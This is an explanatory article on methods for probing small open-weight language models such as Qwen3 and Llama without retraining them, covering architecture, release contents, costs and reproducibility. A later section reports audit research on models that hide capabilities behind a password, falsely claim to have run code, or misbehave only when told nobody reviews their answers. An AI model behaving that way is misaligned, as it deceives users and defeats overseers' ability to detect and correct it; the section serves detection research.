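# Probing small open-weight language models without training them: what can be measured and what cannot

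## What an open-weight release contains and what counts as leaving it unmodified

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run. Models such as Claude run only on servers that their owner controls, and outsiders get back little besides text. Someone who has the weights can look up the probability of every possible next word, record the intermediate numbers the network computes, and overwrite some of those numbers to see what changes. Small models suit this work because they run on ordinary hardware. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked with Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on an Apple machine with 16 GB of memory. In a common kind of study, a researcher takes a finished model from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family and leaves every weight unchanged.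 Researchers usually call such a model "unmodified" or "frozen".

### One prompt through Qwen3-1.7B

Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current chat models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, which for Qwen3 has 151,669 entries, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its index in the list. For example, "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens because all five words are common.

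Each index picks out one row of an embedding matrix, and each row holds 2,048 numbers. (Qwen's configuration file gives the matrix 151,936 rows, 267 more than the tokenizer has entries. The spare rows are padding.) The prompt is now five vectors, one per token position. Each vector is the start of a residual stream, a running total that 28 successive blocks read from and add to. A block makes two additions:

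h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before each step. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 attention heads per block, and in each head the position of "is" produces a query, a vector of 128 numbers. Every position up to and including that one produces a key and a value of the same length. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by √128, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. This lets information computed at "France" reach "is". No position has access to later ones. The model encodes word order by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Each pair of query heads shares one set of keys and values to save memory, so the configuration file lists 16 query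 heads but only 8 key/value heads.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It uses two matrices in parallel, each of which expands the 2,048 numbers to 6,144. It applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the results, multiplies that entry by entry with the other, and projects the product back to 2,048 numbers.

After the last block, only the vector at "is" matters for the next token. The model normalises it and takes its dot product with every row of the embedding matrix, which in this model serves for output as well as input. The results are the logits z, one per row, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

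p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A decoding rule picks a token, with luck "Paris", and the software appends it to the prompt and goes round again.

The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state, or activation. Counting the embedding output there are 29 of them per position, so this short prompt leaves behind 29 × 5 × 2,048 = 296,960 numbers. Kazei keeps only the 29 vectors at the last position of each prompt, where the model has processed the whole question and generated nothing yet. (Even here there is a small trap. In Kazei's stored data the last of the 29 has already gone through the final normalisation, and the others have not.)

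The weights are the numbers that stay fixed from prompt to prompt. The model has 1.72 billion of them, with about 311 million in the embedding matrix and about 50 million in each of the 28 blocks. Three quarters of each block's weights are in the MLP.

### Where the weights come from

Developers set those 1.72 billion numbers in phases. Pretraining takes nearly all the computation. In this phase, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's corpus for Llama 3 contained about 15 trillion tokens. Qwen used about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

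Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes this and defines it as an intermediate phase on more specialised data (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions) still mixed with general text, shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also includes changes to the learning rate and the extension of context length. Companies label the phase inconsistently. Qwen's report describes three stages of "pre-training", but the second, about 5 trillion tokens weighted towards science, code and synthetic text, and the third, on long documents, are both effectively mid-training. The Allen Institute for AI uses the term for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of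 pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and a further 50 or 100 billion of long documents.

The last few billion tokens of pretraining can substantially change how a small base model performs. In an experiment, Meta finished pretraining Llama 3 8B on the training sets of GSM8k and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. The model's scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% for GSM8k and 6.4% for MATH, while the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. For its released models, Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data used in this final phase.

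A "base model" is the model at the end of these stages, before anyone has turned it into an assistant. It is no longer safe to assume that such a model has learned only from ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning in the midtraining mix. A recent base model's ability to follow an instruction therefore need not have come from ordinary prose.

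Post-training produces the instruct model. For Llama 3, Meta ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Qwen put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages, two of them reinforcement learning. It instead distilled Qwen3-1.7B from larger models, first training it on their written answers, then having it generate its own answers while training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This took a tenth of the GPU time of the four-stage process. Llama 3.2 1B relies even more on larger models. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card describes pruning a network and then using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets during pretraining. An odd structure found in one of these small models may therefore come from a larger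 model.

An instruct model also takes input formatted with a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Qwen3's template has a switch for the model's "thinking" mode, and turning it off inserts an empty thinking block before the answer. The last prompt token is then part of the formatting rather than the question, which matters for any study that reads from that position.

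Base and tuned models are easy to confuse because developers name them differently. "Qwen3-1.7B" is the instruct model and "Qwen3-1.7B-Base" is the base model, whereas "Llama 3 8B" is the base model and "Llama 3 8B Instruct" is the tuned one. Meta's report also uses "Llama 3" throughout for results that all come from the Llama 3.1 models of July 2024, not the ones released that April. Some tuned models have no available base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen never released one for Qwen3 32B.

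### What is in the download, and what is missing

Qwen's download page for Qwen3-1.7B-Base lists ten files. Most are small files containing the licence, readme, configuration, and the tokenizer's vocabulary and merging rules. One 3.44 GB file holds the weights. The model's 1.72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, account for all 3.44 GB, so the file can't also contain the optimiser state. This state consists of running averages that a typical optimiser keeps for every weight and needs to resume training where it stopped. Storing them would at least triple the file's size.

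The list also doesn't include the training data, a record of the order in which it was used, or intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). The technical reports outline some of this. Qwen gives token totals, the number of languages and a list of subject areas. Meta reports that Llama 3's data mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The Llama 3.2 model card describes its data as "a new mix of publicly available online data".

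In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) measured these gaps by checking the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, drawn from an existing transparency index. Qwen3 met 5 and Llama 3.1 met 8. None of the 27 open-weight entries included training code or enough information to replicate the data. The highest score among them was 10, while the lowest among the 14 fully open entries was 14. Islam and Zaman note that this difference is partly true by definition, because access to data and code determined both a model's group and part of its score. That overlap is less likely to explain changes over time within a model family. The original Llama report listed its data sources and their proportions, and no later Llama report has matched it. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, scores fell 11 times and rose 6 times.

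The alternative to an open-weight release is usually called "fully open." Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes the two by whether the release includes training data and code, which let people replicate and study a model rather than only run it. Lambert also describes openness as a spectrum, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data, somewhere in the middle. The two fully open families that matter most for research on small models are Pythia, a suite of models in graded sizes that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, and the Allen Institute's OLMo. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the team released its first models with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, along with the whole corpus and tools for finding which text the model was trained on at each step.

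| | Qwen3 and Llama 3 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, configuration, tokenizer | yes | yes |
| Technical report | yes | yes |
| Pretraining data | described in outline | full corpus |
| Order of the data | no | tools to reconstruct it |
| Intermediate checkpoints | no | yes |
| Training code and logs | no | yes |

The number of models released with more than their final weights is still growing. AMD's 16-billion-parameter Instella-MoE came out in September 2026 with checkpoints from every major stage of training, data mixtures and code, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

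Extra material, such as training data and copies of the model saved during training, mainly helps researchers study how a model came to be the way it is. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed individual internal features of Pythia from its random starting weights to its final ones, which is impossible with a single saved copy. Missing data can also spoil studies that seem unrelated to pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones. One suspected cause is that the undisclosed mid-training data already contained the test questions.

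A fully open release can still have a messy training record. The final OLMo 2 7B and 13B base models are merges that average several mid-training runs, so neither is the endpoint of a single run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared files and found that the main copy of OLMo 2 13B was identical to two different checkpoints, one labeled as pretraining and the other as mid-training. At least one of those labels is presumably wrong, and nobody could have noticed such an error in a Qwen release.

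### Four grades of intervention

Studies of downloaded models can be sorted into four grades by what they do to the model. Kazei's study covers the first three.

1. Only running the model. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and had the answers graded: 235 correct, 147 refusals, 402 wrong. Reading off the probabilities of the output tokens belongs here too.
2. Training a separate readout on frozen hidden states. Kazei fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the state just before the first generated token whether the model was about to refuse or to give a wrong answer. It beat the best predictor that had only the question to go on by 7.4 percentage points.
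3. Altering activations during a run. Adding a suitable vector to the hidden state made every answer open like a refusal, though only about a third of those answers went on to be refusals. Once the run ends, the model is exactly what it was.
4. Changing the weights. The team behind *Mecellem Models* (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mostly Turkish text with a legal focus. The result has the same 28 layers and the same hidden size of 2,048, but it is a different model.

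The first three grades are the subject of everything that follows, and the fourth comes in only for comparison.

Papers in the second and third grades often claim to need "no training", which nearly always means no training of the subject model. Something else usually does get trained. A probe has its own weights, and so does a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Xu and colleagues trained a series of these autoencoders, one per Pythia checkpoint. Kazei found one steering vector by direct optimisation, adjusting the vector until it had the desired effect on the output. The subject model stays frozen in all these cases, but the distinction matters when interpreting a result, because anything with trainable weights can learn things the subject model never represented in any useful sense.

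The third and fourth grades differ less than they appear to. Adding the same vector at the same layer on every run has the same effect as writing a constant into that layer's weights. The practical difference is that a researcher can switch the vector off, vary its strength and compare runs with and without it, and the file on disk never changes.

Compressed copies cause more trouble in practice. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, so a quantised model differs slightly from the released one even without further training, and some quantised models have also been trained further. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 1B lists two official quantised versions. One took 1.7 GPU hours to make, and the other took about 1,300 because Meta put the model through another full round of supervised fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the second version to save memory and reports findings about "Llama 3.2 1B,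 unmodified" has unknowingly studied a fourth-grade model.

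## Why studies leave the model unmodified, and when they should not

Individual users can now fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on new examples. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, notes that one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough to fine-tune LLaMA-7B. Many studies of Qwen and Llama models still leave the weights unchanged. Some of the usual reasons concern what a result means and others concern the researcher's resources, and they are not all equally sound.

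### The released model is what others use

A finding about a released model applies to every copy of it. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. The paper points out that developers may inherit such failures from the models they build on. A similar catalogue for someone's private fine-tune would be of little use to those developers.

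However, many people run something other than the released file. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists more than twenty public fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B alone, whose names suggest uses such as medicine and legal advice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial chat services surround the model with hidden system prompts, filters, web search and other components. It recommends that researchers who care about AI's effects on people generally study the deployed systems. So this reason for leaving Qwen3-14B unmodified is good for claims about the model itself but weak for claims about what users experience.

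### Fine-tuning can create the property being measured

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples to make its answers easier to score may change how often it refuses harmful requests, which is a problem if a researcher wants to measure those refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), refusal was weaker at the end of 22 of 40 fine-tuning runs on harmless data.

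The size of such side effects depends on the training recipe. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) reports experiments that taught new facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Full fine-tuning at a high learning rate lowered the models' accuracy on other tasks by 0.31 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was 0.34. At a fifth of the learning rate it was 0.09, although that run also used higher numerical precision. The model recalled about 99% of the new facts in both cases. Two groups could therefore teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the same facts equally well and then measure very different accuracy on other tasks.

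A model's results can also depend on how an instruction is phrased. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) examined this dependence and found that the effect of fine-tuning varied across three sizes of Qwen3 and with the instructions used in training. For Qwen3-8B, the differences between training instructions were in the same direction in all three repeats of the training. This is suggestive, but three repeats are too few to show how much training runs vary.

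The best reason for leaving a model unmodified is that it keeps the researcher's own training recipe out of the measurement. But an instruct model has already been fine-tuned by its developer, so the measurement still includes the effects of Alibaba's or Meta's recipe. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares many released models and acknowledges that the differences "do not by themselves establish causal training mechanisms". One difficulty is that a public instruct model combines the effects of several training stages, which nobody outside the company can separate.

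A study of training itself has to modify the model, but a control can deal with most of the problem this creates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with identical settings for every run. It then served each released model and its tuned versions side by side on the same machine, and compared only versions of the same model.

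### Other groups can study the same object

A company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the measurement. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) gives this instability as its reason for using only downloadable models, whose "parameter weights are fixed and will not change after the study is conducted".

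That is a reason to prefer downloadable weights, but not a reason to leave them unmodified, because a fine-tuned model is just as fixed as the original once its maker publishes the file. For example, AuditBench, a suite of models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, lets different groups test their methods on the same altered models. The original model has the added advantage of accumulated research. If one group probes Qwen3-8B and another steers it, their results concern the same weights, so a third group can combine the findings.

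Even an unmodified model takes some care to keep the same. Michaelov and colleagues note that quantisation, hardware and software versions can all alter its behaviour. A developer can also update or withdraw a download. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B, which took up 29.5 GB, on a machine with 480 GB of memory. Its code automatically loads Qwen3-4B instead if less than 64 GB is available. This never happened in the reported experiments, but anyone who repeats them with less memory than that will be studying a different model and could easily miss it.

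### Running a model costs less than training it

A weight in 16-bit format takes 2 bytes, so 8 billion weights take 16 GB. EleutherAI suggests allowing up to 20% more for overhead, for a total of up to about 19 GB. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, NVIDIA lists 16 GB as the minimum and recommends 33 GB.

Long prompts can use up that extra room. While a model generates text, the software normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key/value heads of 128 numbers, so in 16-bit format every token adds

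2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes.

A prompt of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 1.1 GB. One that fills the model's 131,072-token context needs 17 GB, more than the weights need.

Full training needs far more. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error.) In mixed precision, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, the bytes per parameter are

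2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy of the weight) + 8 (two averages) = 16.

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes 128 GB of memory, before counting the activations stored to compute gradients. The 16-byte figure comes from *ZeRO* (2019), which reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would not train on a 32 GB card with standard software, although its weights occupied only 3 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure. Optimisers that store the two averages in 8 bits each reduce the total to 10 bytes per parameter, or 80 GB for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

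Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, X and Y, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + XYᵀ

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and X and Y have 16 columns each, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 128-fold reduction. Only those numbers need gradients and optimiser averages. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported a threefold cut in GPU memory for GPT-3. For Llama 3.1 8B, FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* reports memory use of about 31 GB with 16-bit weights and about 8 GB with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits. Its adapter, the set of added matrices, had 2.36 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take up less than 40 MB, so nearly all the memory goes to the frozen weights, activations and working space.

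| Task, for a model of 8 billion parameters | Memory |
|---|---|
| Hold the 16-bit weights | 16 GB |
| Run it on short prompts | about 19 GB |
| Train all weights with Adam | 128 GB plus activations |
| Train all weights with an 8-bit optimiser | 80 GB plus activations |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights, FinLoRA's figure | about 31 GB |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights, FinLoRA's figure | about 8 GB |

LoRA reduces memory use more than computation. EleutherAI estimates that processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and that the backward pass, which computes gradients, takes another 4. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, and LoRA skips this for the frozen ones. That leaves roughly 4 of the 6 operations, in line with the 67% that Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives for LoRA's compute relative to full fine-tuning. This is still about twice the computation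 needed to run the model on the same text without training.

Cost is no longer a decisive reason to leave an 8-billion-parameter model unmodified. LoRA takes less memory than full fine-tuning, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Anyone who trains a model with LoRA and then inspects its weights may therefore be looking at structure that comes from LoRA itself.

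### Scientific reasons and convenient ones

A simple way to tell a scientific reason from one of convenience is to ask whether it would still apply if hardware were free. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), a study of attention in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, has both kinds. The researchers loaded the weights in 8-bit "so each model fits a single 24 GB GPU", which is a reason of convenience. They also checked that their 8-bit results matched 16-bit ones, which is the right way to treat such a choice. Their reason for including OLMo-2 was scientific, because it is the only one of the four main models with intermediate checkpoints.

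Some reasons belong to both kinds, because small models are convenient for researchers and also make results easier for others to check. *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) explains that it uses small models, many of them from Qwen, partly because of energy use and partly so that others can repeat the work on a laptop.

Leaving the weights unmodified protects against only one kind of mistake. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The classifiers could tell, better than chance, whether a piece of evidence bore on the causal question in the prompt. Although all three models were unmodified, Kong and Li note that this result does not "establish that the model uses this information during generation".

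### When prompts do not bring a behaviour out

One successful prompt shows that a frozen model can do something, but even a thousand failed prompts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the next might work. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities unless given a password. They found that, without the password, fine-tuning was the best way to bring out the capabilities and steering was ineffective.

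Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because enough examples can teach a model a behaviour it never had. Seeing the behaviour after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was capable of it before. One remedy is to restrict the training so tightly that it can teach the model very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes. *Bits That Count* draws a related distinction by measuring information, and reports that a few bits from one example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the capability already exists.

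Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply the idea to unwanted behaviours. They collect blatant examples of a behaviour and train on them for 100 steps, updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Another model then scores answers to prompts kept out of training. Their measure, "Recovered Elicitability", is

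R(p) = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them.

If the model already has the behaviour somewhere, a small p should be enough to make it appear widely. Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, so the experiment needs controls, either other models without the behaviour or other behaviours that the same model is thought to lack.

Their test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, published in November 2026, could be checked against independent results. The automated search behind *WeirdChat* had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it had not. After about a million attempts, it had found none that made the model lash out at a user in anger, and after about 920,000, none that made it recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues made 500 examples for each behaviour and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each set. Every 10 training steps, the model answered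 50 held-out prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

Before training, Qwen scored at most 1 on all three behaviours. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10% (R = 0.24) and recommending drugs at 15% (R = 0.11). These are percentages of the adapter, so the share of the model's 35 billion weights is far smaller. If p, the fraction trained, is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is 100%, the model learns all three behaviours and the difference between them disappears.

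The result agrees with the prompt search, but there are other possible explanations. Claiming to have run code resembles a coding assistant's ordinary work, while Qwen's safety training presumably discouraged the two control behaviours, so the method may partly measure how far each behaviour is from what the model already does. The examples also came from different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 for fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the controls. Finally, the judge declined to score 8.6% of the answers in the drug experiment, which might have lowered that experiment's curve if those answers were the worst ones.

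A second experiment partly addresses this. Kane and colleagues trained Google's Gemma3-27b-it to express distress, which it is known to do in long conversations, and compared this with the harmless habits of answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. At 5% of the adapter, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for the others. Gemma scored 15 for distress before training, which inflates the ratio. Subtracting that score gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or 0.83, so the difference remains.

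The clearest evidence that studies should sometimes modify the model comes from models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour. The team trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, along with five controls. The team could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompt attack, with 100 answers per attack from each model. After training 5% of the parameters, they could distinguish the misbehaving model from its control in all five pairs. These runs took between 14 and 89 minutes each on one GPU.

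This test is promising but not yet an established audit method. It needs examples of the suspected behaviour and does not reveal the prompt that triggers that behaviour. Nobody has measured how often it gives false alarms or misses the behaviour.

### Starting from the question

The choice should follow from what the researcher wants to know.

- What does the released model do, or what do its hidden states contain? Leave the weights alone, and record the exact version, precision and software.
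- What does a certain kind of training do? Train the model, repeat the run with several random seeds, and test the released version under the same conditions as a control.
- Does the model have a capability or tendency that ordinary prompts miss? Search with prompts first, since one success settles it. A probe may also find information that the answers don't show. If nothing turns up and the absence matters, train a little, with control behaviours and preferably control models, and report how much training it took.
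- How will the model respond to further training? A short trial may be unavoidable, because models that look alike can learn differently, as *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) separates tasks where information from the untrained model is enough to predict the outcome from those where a trial run adds something, and from those where uncertainty remains either way.
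- Where did a behaviour come from? Choose a model with published data or checkpoints. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) leaves out Qwen and Llama because their pretraining data is unavailable, and fine-tuning them would not have supplied it.

Some projects need to both measure a model and train it, and they should measure the unmodified model first. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) compared hidden states in the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct to divide the layers into stages. They then tested which stage limited performance on a task and fine-tuned only the layers in that stage.

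## Choosing the models and making a run repeatable

Two groups can use the same weights without training them and still get different results. Before running the first prompt, each group has to choose a model, a thinking mode, an exact set of files, the template around the prompt, a number format and a rule for picking tokens. Any of these choices can change the output, but papers often report little beyond the model's name.

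### Family and size

Alibaba's newest small dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, appear to be the Qwen3.5 series of early 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) lists sizes of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed in early December 2026. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), but a computer still has to store all of them, which takes 70 GB in 16-bit format.

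An older model can be easier to study than a newer one. Of the 24 layers that Qwen lists for Qwen3.5-2B, 18 use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. The other 6 use ordinary attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, so a method that reads attention weights covers only a quarter of the layers. The older Qwen3-1.7B uses ordinary attention in all 28 of its layers, which is a good reason to keep using it.

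Llama-3.1-8B and the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 date from 2024. Researchers still use them partly because they have no successor of similar size. The smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion parameters. The older models are also ordinary transformers with no thinking mode to control, and there are two years of published results to compare with. However, developers may have since fixed a weakness found in Llama-3.1-8B, so a study that makes claims about current models should pair it with a newer one.

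A claim about language models in general needs evidence from at least two model families. Models from one family share much of their training data and their post-training recipe, and a finding may be due to either. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested whether small models produce exactly the same text on three types of GPU. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answers to 31% of questions changed with the GPU for Llama-3.2-3B and 99% for Qwen3-4B, so testing only the Llama model would have badly underestimated the problem. Agreement between two families is still modest evidence, because their developers use much of the same public web text. Comparing dozens of models can provide stronger evidence.

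A second size from the same family can't replace a second family. Qwen trained its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of the same larger ones, so a quirk of the larger models could turn up in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and a paper could count one quirk as two independent results. Models from different families may not be independent either. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Qwen and a Llama model on answers from its own R1 model. Two sizes from one family are useful for testing whether an effect grows with scale while most other things stay similar.

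The model also has to be large enough for the task. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. It solved an average of about 4%, or just over one problem, across 64 attempts at each. A score this low has almost no room to fall, so an experiment could hardly detect what damages the ability. Scores can even be below chance. Qwen reports 11.9% for Qwen3.5-0.8B in thinking mode on GPQA, where guessing among four options would get 25%. Many responses probably never reached a readable answer, in which case the score is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

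### Base or instruct, thinking on or off

A base model suits questions about what pretraining produced, and an instruct model suits questions about refusals or assistant behaviour. If someone studies only the instruct model, the effects they attribute to pretraining may come from post-training. When a developer publishes both models, as Qwen does for Qwen3.5 0.8B, running the same test on each is an easy way to check for this.

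Thinking mode makes the model write out its reasoning before the answer. It usually raises scores, but it makes the output longer and moves the answer far from the question, which complicates any study of hidden states. Artificial Analysis needed more than 200 million output tokens to run its set of benchmarks on the 4B or 9B model.

Defaults can differ within one series. Qwen3.5-2B has thinking off by default, while Qwen3.5-9B has it on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 2B model scores 55.3 without thinking and 66.5 with it. The 9B model scores 82.5, presumably in its default mode. Comparing the two models at their defaults would therefore show a 27-point gap, but 11 of those points come from thinking being off in the 2B model rather than from the difference in size.

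Turning thinking on or off can also reverse the ranking of two models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, Qwen3.5-2B scores lower than the older Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off (61.2 against 68.2) but higher with thinking on (78.6 against 72.5). Reporting only one of these comparisons would mislead readers about progress between the two generations.

Old scripts can set the wrong thinking mode without anyone noticing. Qwen3 accepted a command in the prompt to turn thinking on or off. Qwen3.5 doesn't officially support that command, so a script written for Qwen3 may leave thinking on. Qwen4-35B-A3B has four levels of reasoning effort as well as an off setting, so "thinking on" doesn't fully describe a run.

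A length limit causes a similar mistake. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most questions and 81,920 for hard contest problems. It also warns that Qwen3.5-2B is more likely than the other Qwen3.5 models to get stuck in a loop while thinking. If the software cuts off such a response and the grader marks it wrong, the score mixes wrong answers with missing ones. Reporting how many responses reached the limit separates the two.

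### The exact revision

A name such as "Qwen3.5-2B" refers to a folder on Hugging Face whose owner can change the files. The template or the default decoding settings may change even when the weights don't. Download tools normally fetch the latest version, so two groups can download different versions of a model under the same name. Each version has a commit hash, a string that identifies it, and giving this hash to the software that loads the model ensures that the same files are loaded every time.

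Shortened names cause the same error. Cooper and colleagues give the full name, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, when they describe their experiment, but shorten it to "Qwen3-4B" in their results. The original Qwen3-4B is an earlier release with different weights, so someone who worked from the results table would download the wrong model.

A repeatable run also needs a fixed software version. In its instructions for Qwen3.5, Qwen tells users to install nightly builds or development branches of several programs that run the model, so two people who follow them a week apart may run different code.

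### The chat template

For an instruct model, the developer's chat template is the safe choice, because post-training used that format. Omitting it, or using one with a base model that never trained on it, can produce poor answers that have little to do with the model's ability.

Even official templates add different text to the prompt. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 template added a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud, while the Llama 3.1 template added a knowledge cutoff and a date. The DeepSeek models had no system message, and their prompt ended with the marker that opens the thinking section. Differences between these models' results may therefore come partly from their prompts. Giving every model the same system message removes one difference but may move some models away from the format they were trained on, so it is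 worth running the comparison with and without this change.

Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, so the prompts change if a run continues past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ between GPUs when a set of runs covered two calendar days. They fixed the date for their reported experiments. Saving the complete formatted prompt, or preferably its token IDs, would expose the problem.

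Qwen's template also removes the thinking text from earlier turns of a conversation. Qwen advises against keeping this text in the history, so software that builds the conversation without the template has to remove it itself.

### Numerical precision and quantisation

Developers usually release Qwen and Llama weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that stores the fractional part of a number in 7 bits, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. BF16 is the natural default because it needs no conversion and covers nearly the same range as FP32. FP16 is more precise but can't represent numbers above 65,504, so large activations can overflow. FP32 avoids both BF16's low precision and FP16's overflow, but Yuan and colleagues found that it doubled memory use and running time.

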